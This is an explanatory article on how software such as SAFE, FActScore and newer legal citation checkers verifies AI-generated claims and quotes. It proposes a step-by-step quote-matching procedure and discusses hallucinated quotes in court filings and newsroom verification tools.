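Suppose a chatbot writes, "Anna Reyes has been mayor since 2019. She is closing the library on Sundays to save on heating." SAFE would check this in five steps, which Zhao, Liu and colleagues lay out in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025):

1. A language model splits the answer into single facts, such as "She is closing the library on Sundays."
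2. It rewrites each fact so that it makes sense alone. "She" becomes "Anna Reyes".
3. It discards facts that have nothing to do with the user's question.
4. For each remaining fact, it writes a Google query and reads the results, by default five times.
5. It decides whether the results support the fact.

SAFE's first step comes almost unchanged from FActScore, a 2023 checker that compares every fact with a single Wikipedia page. That page often doesn't contain enough information. When a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty mentioned that Taylor Hackford had directed *The Devil's Advocate*, FActScore rejected the statement because it isn't on Flaherty's Wikipedia page, although it is on the film's.

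*VeriFastScore* (2025) also lists a third early system, RARR, which searches for evidence and then edits the text to agree with it. This editing is convenient for a wrong date but risky for a quote. If RARR replaced "libraries are a luxury" with the nearest thing Reyes really said, the article would be accurate, but the editor might never learn that the writer's chatbot had been inventing quotes.

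### SAFE against human raters

DeepMind compared SAFE's verdicts with human ratings of about 16,000 facts, and the two agreed on 72%. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right 76 times. It also cost about a twentieth as much as the human raters. The researchers called this performance "superhuman". According to VentureBeat, the AI critic Gary Marcus replied that the word might only mean "better than an underpaid crowd worker", and compared it to calling 1985 chess software superhuman.

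Marcus had a point, and the comparison has other problems. The human ratings came from the FActScore project, whose raters could consult only preset Wikipedia pages, while SAFE could search all of Google. SAFE may have won some of its 76 cases only because it had better sources. The sample was also small, so SAFE's true share of wins could be anywhere from about 67% to 83%.

SAFE agreed with the human raters in 72% of cases. If it was right in all of those and in 76% of the rest, its overall accuracy would be 0.72 + 0.76 × 0.28, or about 93%. Zhao and colleagues got a lower figure when they had three people with full internet access judge 786 facts from AI-written biographies. SAFE agreed with the majority on 84% of the facts, and FActScore on 70%. None of these raters phoned people, as a magazine checker does.

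SAFE was cheaper than people but slow. In the same test, it took almost 29 minutes and 49 cents per answer when it checked the facts one at a time.

### Claim checkers since SAFE

Zhao and colleagues built a simpler checker, BAFE, that checks Wikipedia first and runs a single Google search only for facts it can't find there. It agreed with the human majority on 89% of the facts, in about seven minutes and for seven cents an answer. Its single search did better than SAFE's five, partly because the extra searches mostly returned duplicates and misleading snippets.

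Other researchers found faults in how SAFE splits text into claims. *VERISCORE* (2024) describes a test on five texts in which SAFE discarded 11% of 211 claims as not worth checking, although more than half of the discarded claims were relevant. *VeriFact* (2025) reports that 12.68% of the facts SAFE extracted were incomplete, which can change the meaning of the original sentence.

A newer system, *EAVer* (2026), groups related claims and reuses the evidence it finds. It searches only when its confidence in a claim is low. This saves money, but it would let the model judge some quotes from memory.

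### Why claim checkers are wrong for quotes

Given the sentence *"Libraries are a luxury," said Reyes*, a claim checker will rewrite it as something like "Anna Reyes said that libraries are a luxury." A search then finds articles about a mayor who is cutting library hours to save money. The checker could reasonably rate the claim as supported, because it compares meanings and the meaning is close. Rewriting facts so that they stand alone adds to the problem, because it may change the exact words that need checking.

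Checking a quote also requires different sources. Any reliable page can confirm the year Reyes took office, and several are better than one. But a quote usually has one source record, and ten news articles that print the same words may all have copied them from each other (circular sourcing).

### A procedure for quotes

A program for checking quotes could work like this:

1. **Find each quote and its speaker.** The program lists every passage in quotation marks, along with the person, date and occasion the article gives for it, and leaves out song titles and words used ironically.
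2. **Fetch the source record.** If the article links to a news story that quotes a speech, the program follows the trail to the speech. If it can't open a page, it reports that and doesn't guess.
3. **Align the wording.** It finds the passage in the record that needs the fewest changes to become the printed quote.
4. **Classify the differences.** Curly quotation marks and line breaks are harmless. The program checks that ellipses and brackets don't hide anything important. It flags every other change of wording.
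5. **Read the surrounding passage.** It checks that all parts of the quote come from one continuous statement, and that the sentences on either side don't change the meaning.
6. **Confirm the speaker.** The record has to show that the person named in the article said these words.
7. **Send what remains to a person**, with the printed quote and the record side by side.

The first step is harder than it looks, because an article may introduce a speaker once and then write "she said" for two pages. In 2023, the BBC released Citron, a program for this job. Its overall success rate at recognizing quotes and sources and working out who "she" was was only about 60%, according to researchers writing in Columbia Journalism Review about using language models to study whom journalists quote. They believed that language models could now do the job. Because a model can alter a quote while extracting it,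 they recommend using code to confirm that the extracted words appear verbatim in the original text.

Steps 3 and 4 need little or no AI, because ordinary code can compare two strings of words. Steps 5 and 6 probably do need it, because detecting that an answer belongs to a different question requires understanding the conversation. Northeastern University's *Whose Quotes Get Cleaned Up?* (2026), an experiment on how news sites tidy what people say, follows a rule its author calls "genAI-last", which means trying every other reasonable computational method before using a language model. That seems a good rule here too, because it limits the number of unpredictable steps.

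Step 6 also has to check that the speaker exists. Techdirt reported in June 2026 that one site, News-USA Today, had quoted five of the invented Electronic Frontier Foundation employees mentioned earlier, all within two months. A name that isn't on the organization's staff page should go straight to a human reviewer.

### How close is close enough?

Programs usually measure how far apart two texts are by their edit distance, the smallest number of words somebody would have to add, drop or replace to turn one into the other. If the record has the words a₁ … aₘ and the printed quote has b₁ … bₙ, the program fills in a table of distances between their opening parts:

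D(i, j) = min( D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + c )

Here c is 0 if the words aᵢ and bⱼ are the same and 1 if they differ. The three options correspond to dropping a word, adding one, and keeping or replacing one. The table starts from D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j, because turning i words into nothing takes i deletions. Dividing the final distance by the length of the longer text and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity score:

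similarity = 1 − D(m, n) / max(m, n)

Suppose a recording has Mayor Reyes saying, "We are, you know, not going to cut the, the reading program, and I told the council that in January." That is 20 words. The table compares three printed versions with it, ignoring punctuation:

| Change in the printed quote | Edit distance | Similarity | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops "you know" and the repeated "the" | 3 | 85% | Harmless tidying |
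| Drops "not" | 1 | 95% | Says the opposite |
| Replaces "January" with "February" | 1 | 95% | Gets the date wrong |

No cutoff works, because a program that accepts everything above 80% accepts a quote that reverses the mayor's promise, and one that requires 97% rejects the tidied version, which most newspapers would print. Longer quotes make the problem worse, as they do with Quote-Tuning's overlap score.

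A low similarity score doesn't prove that a misquote changes the meaning, either. A brief in the patent case *Gametek v. Zynga*, written before chatbots, quoted a court as calling something "so theoretical and broad". The court had written "so abstract and sweeping". Two of the four words are wrong, so the similarity is 50%. A judge looking for a material change in meaning might not find one, though a magazine checker would still correct the quote.

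Other matching rules have the same problem. *'The Order in the Horse's Heart'* (2026), a study of biblical allusions in fiction, verified quotes from the King James Bible by searching for four-word fragments of each. If one matching fragment is enough, a genuine opening with an invented ending will pass, as it did with one of Jonah Lehrer's Dylan quotes. If every fragment has to match, the program will catch the missing "not", because three of the 16 fragments in the printed quote span the place where it was dropped, but it will also flag the missing "you know". To score its checker, *EAVer* pairs claims with reference claims at a similarity of just 50%, which is fine for deciding which two claims belong together but far too low for checking a quote.

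The score is useful for finding the right passage in step 3. After that, the program should check which words changed. It can ignore a short list of differences the publication allows, such as "um", repeated words and the capital letter at the start. If the publication forbids any tidying, this list can be almost empty. A person reviews all other differences, starting with changes to negations, numbers, names and words like "will", "may" and "must".

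### What happens to 1,000 quotes

Suppose a publisher runs 1,000 quotes through such a program. It finds a source record for 800 of them, and 5% of these are false. It finds no record for the other 200, and 20% of these are false, because invented quotes are more often ones that checkers can't look up. Where there is a record, the program flags 95% of the false quotes and mistakenly flags 5% of the genuine ones. These rates are made up, but the pattern would hold even if they changed quite a lot.

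| Quotes | Number | Accepted | Flagged | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine, with a record | 760 | 722 | 38 | 0 |
| False, with a record | 40 | 2 | 38 | 0 |
| Genuine, no record | 160 | 0 | 0 | 160 |
| False, no record | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| All | 1,000 | 724 | 76 | 200 |

The program catches 38 false quotes, misses two and wrongly flags 38 genuine ones. But half of the 80 false quotes are in the undecided group, so the outcome depends mostly on how the publisher handles that group. If an editor in a hurry lets those quotes through, 42 false quotes reach print. If the program treats "not found" as "false", it wrongly flags 198 genuine quotes instead of 38.

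If people check only the quotes the program flagged or couldn't classify, they check 276 instead of 1,000. At ten minutes each, that takes 46 hours instead of 167.

If the writer were careful and only four of the 800 quotes with a record were false, the program would still wrongly flag about 40 genuine ones, and only about one flag in 11 would be right. An editor who has dismissed ten false alarms in a row may well dismiss the eleventh flag too. For careful writers, reducing false alarms matters more than raising the detection rate from 95% to 97%, and the best way to reduce them is to have clean transcripts.

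### False quotes in court filings

Courts are a good place to test quote checkers because judges' decisions are public. Lawyers who quote a decision have to say where the quote appears, often down to the page, and opposing lawyers have good reason to check it.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on AI-hallucinated material. It listed 2,334 decisions by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The total covers every kind of invented material, and most entries involve invented cases.

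The database has a separate tag for false quotes. At the end of May, 14 of the 50 newest entries had this tag, and in a January version of the list, 10 of 50 did. If about a quarter of all entries have it, the database now holds around 560 cases with false quotes. This is a rough estimate from two sets of 50 entries, and the real number could easily be 400 or 750.

In eight of those 24 cases, the entry lists no invented decisions. Everything the party cited seems to have existed, so a tool that only checks whether cases exist would have found nothing wrong. In one of the eight, *Miller v. Regions Bank*, a lawyer using ChatGPT put four false quotes into a filing. The court disqualified the lawyer from the case and barred them from practicing before it for six months.

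The total number of cases seems to be falling, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin mostly credits better AI tools and told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." But false quotes that nobody noticed aren't in the database. Many of its entries also involve people who had no lawyer to check for them. On 12 October, Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 885 American entries for people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers.

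### Tools for checking legal quotes

The simplest tools check only whether a case exists. Free Law Project, an American nonprofit, offers one for free, and its developer version compares all the citations in a brief with more than 18 million in its CourtListener database. Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that the lookup doesn't show whether a case supports the point it is cited for, and that checking this "still takes a careful read".

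SAFE wouldn't have caught a quote that *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) takes from a real filing. The brief cited *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* as the source of the sentence "The duty to supervise is nondelegable." The decision is real, the citation is correct, and the idea fits the case, but the sentence isn't in the opinion.

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, tested AI systems on errors like this. They took 1,000 excerpts from appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT, and planted errors in half. To create the misquotes, they had a model replace a word or two with synonyms, changing "falls within those carve-outs" to "resides within those exclusions", for example. They added 300 statements by language models about what a court had decided. The systems could search CourtListener and the web.

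The system that caught the most errors, built on GPT-5, found 95.2% of the misquotes in the test portion, 83.2% of the claims that misrepresented a decision, and 52.8% of the wrong page numbers. But across all kinds of error, only 40.8% of its flags were right. About 76% of the flags from Anthropic's Claude Code with the newer Opus 4.8 model were right, but it caught only 63% of the errors.

In ordinary briefs, which contain far fewer errors than these excerpts, an even larger share of the flags would be wrong. But some of the flags counted as false alarms were correct. The GPT-5 system found more than ten mistakes that the lawyers themselves had made years earlier, including the one in *Gametek*.

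The systems made mistakes similar to those in the 1,000-quote example. The test included 132 correct citations that a CourtListener lookup couldn't find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as fake, while GPT-5 flagged 25% and often found the case elsewhere. GPT-5 also ran out of its 30 allowed steps on almost a third of the excerpts, sometimes after repeating a search that had already failed.

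Models are particularly weak at the fifth step of the procedure, reading the passage. Verma gave 14 model configurations a paragraph from a legal document with the case or page it cited, and asked whether the citation supported the point. When he substituted an unrelated case, they detected the error 93% to 100% of the time. When he changed only the page number, so that the page came from the right case but often dealt with another issue, they detected 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. They tended to accept a page because it was about the right subject.

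Telling the models to verify support on the exact page helped, but it also made them reject more good citations. Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly rejected 4.1% of the valid citations in court opinions but caught 36.5% of the wrong pages. GPT-4o caught 60.6% but wrongly rejected more than a third of the valid citations. Neither would be much use to an editor as the only check on context.

Charlotin has built his own checker, PelAIkan. According to his database, it found at least two hallucinations in a brief from *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, where the court hadn't established whether the brief contained any. This is the developer's account of one case, so it shows what such a tool can do but not how often it is wrong.

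### Two ways to get past a quote matcher

A legal quote checker has to search only the decision that the brief cites. When judges reprimand a lawyer for a false quote, they often reprint it, and the reprimand goes into the same databases as every other decision. A program that searched every decision for the *Zubulake* sentence might find it in an opinion explaining that it was false. After *Mata v. Avianca*, the two big commercial services, Westlaw and Lexis, at first included the full text of a case that ChatGPT had invented, with links from its citations to other fake cases. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes how they replaced the text with an image within days. Both services now put warnings on such decisions, and Lexis plans to tell users whether the problem is a fictional case or a fictional quote from a real one.

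The other way is to delete the quotation marks. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware case, *Leiske v. Kidd*, in which a lawyer removed the marks from invented quotes but left the false statements of law in the brief. A quote checker would then have nothing to check. According to Vaquill, an Oregon court called a similar correction a coverup because somebody had deleted the fake cases but kept the claims. Newsrooms should likewise require that when an editor turns a failed quote into a paraphrase, somebody checks the paraphrase as a new claim.

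### Newsroom tools

Newsrooms have published much less about how well their tools work. Der Spiegel's AI checker works much like SAFE and has no public accuracy figures. The Tow Center has been testing a program for the first step of the procedure, extracting quotes. The center compares the program's output with articles that a researcher labeled by hand. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that the goal is "eventually achieving a nearly perfect match".

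The software company Atex sells publishers a tool called JEDI that turns interview recordings into articles, then checks the claims in each article against the transcript. This is the right comparison, and few other tools make it, but Atex gives no results. Atex also says JEDI can expand dialogue that is "condensed or unclear" to help readers. If the expanded words end up inside quotation marks, the tool has altered the quote, so publishers should make sure the final check uses the untouched transcript, and preferably the audio.

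### Interviews, paywalls and translations

The reporter may have the only record of an unpublished interview. If there is a recording, software can transcribe it, match each quote to the transcript and give the editor a link to the right ten seconds of audio. The editor should listen whenever the quote and the transcript differ, because the transcript may be wrong. The reporter still supplies the recording, but that matters little if the reporter's only mistake was trusting a chatbot too much. Confidential interviews are harder to check because a reporter who has promised to protect a source can't upload the recording to an outside company's server. The software would have to run on the publisher's own computers, or a person would have to check those quotes.

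When a paywall blocks a source, a quote checker can mistake its lack of access for evidence that the quote is invented. Liu and colleagues found that about a fifth of the American court opinions their systems retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. Commercial services that have both may charge up to $100 for a search. In Canada, a free public database covers nearly all decisions since 2001, so an Ontario tribunal could say that verifying a case takes "a simple search". Access to books and newspaper archives is closer to the American situation. A program that hits a paywall should therefore report "couldn't open" separately from "opened and didn't find", because only the second is evidence against the quote.

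Word matching doesn't work on translated quotes. Suppose a German newspaper translates Reyes's "We will close the library on Sundays", and an American writer translates it back as "We're going to shut the library on Sundays." The meaning is the same, but half the words are different. Since Reyes said it in English, the program should look for the English original and treat the second version as an altered quote. If she had spoken German, no English version could match, and a person who reads both languages would have to compare the translation with the German. Software can help by checking that the German words are in the record and that names, numbers and negations are the same in the translation. The article should say that the quote is a translation.

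### Should software contact the speaker?

When there is no record of a quote, the remaining step is to ask the person quoted. Michael Moynihan and the reporters who exposed Vandermeersch's quotes got their best evidence by contacting people. A program could contact thousands of people cheaply, by emailing everyone quoted in an article their quotes and a button for "yes, I said this".

There are good reasons to keep a person in charge of it. The email tells its recipient what the article will contain, which a reporter investigating a company may not want to reveal yet. Some speakers will deny things they said, and The New Yorker avoids reading quotes back for that reason. Others will click "yes" without reading, particularly if they get dozens of these messages a week. The answer is also only reliable if the address belongs to the speaker. Relotius set up email accounts for people he had invented,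 and he could have used them to confirm his own quotes.

A sensible division of labor is for the program to find contact details independently of the writer, draft the message and track who hasn't replied. A human checker decides whether to send the message, whether to include the exact words of the quote, and how to interpret an answer like "I might have said something like that."
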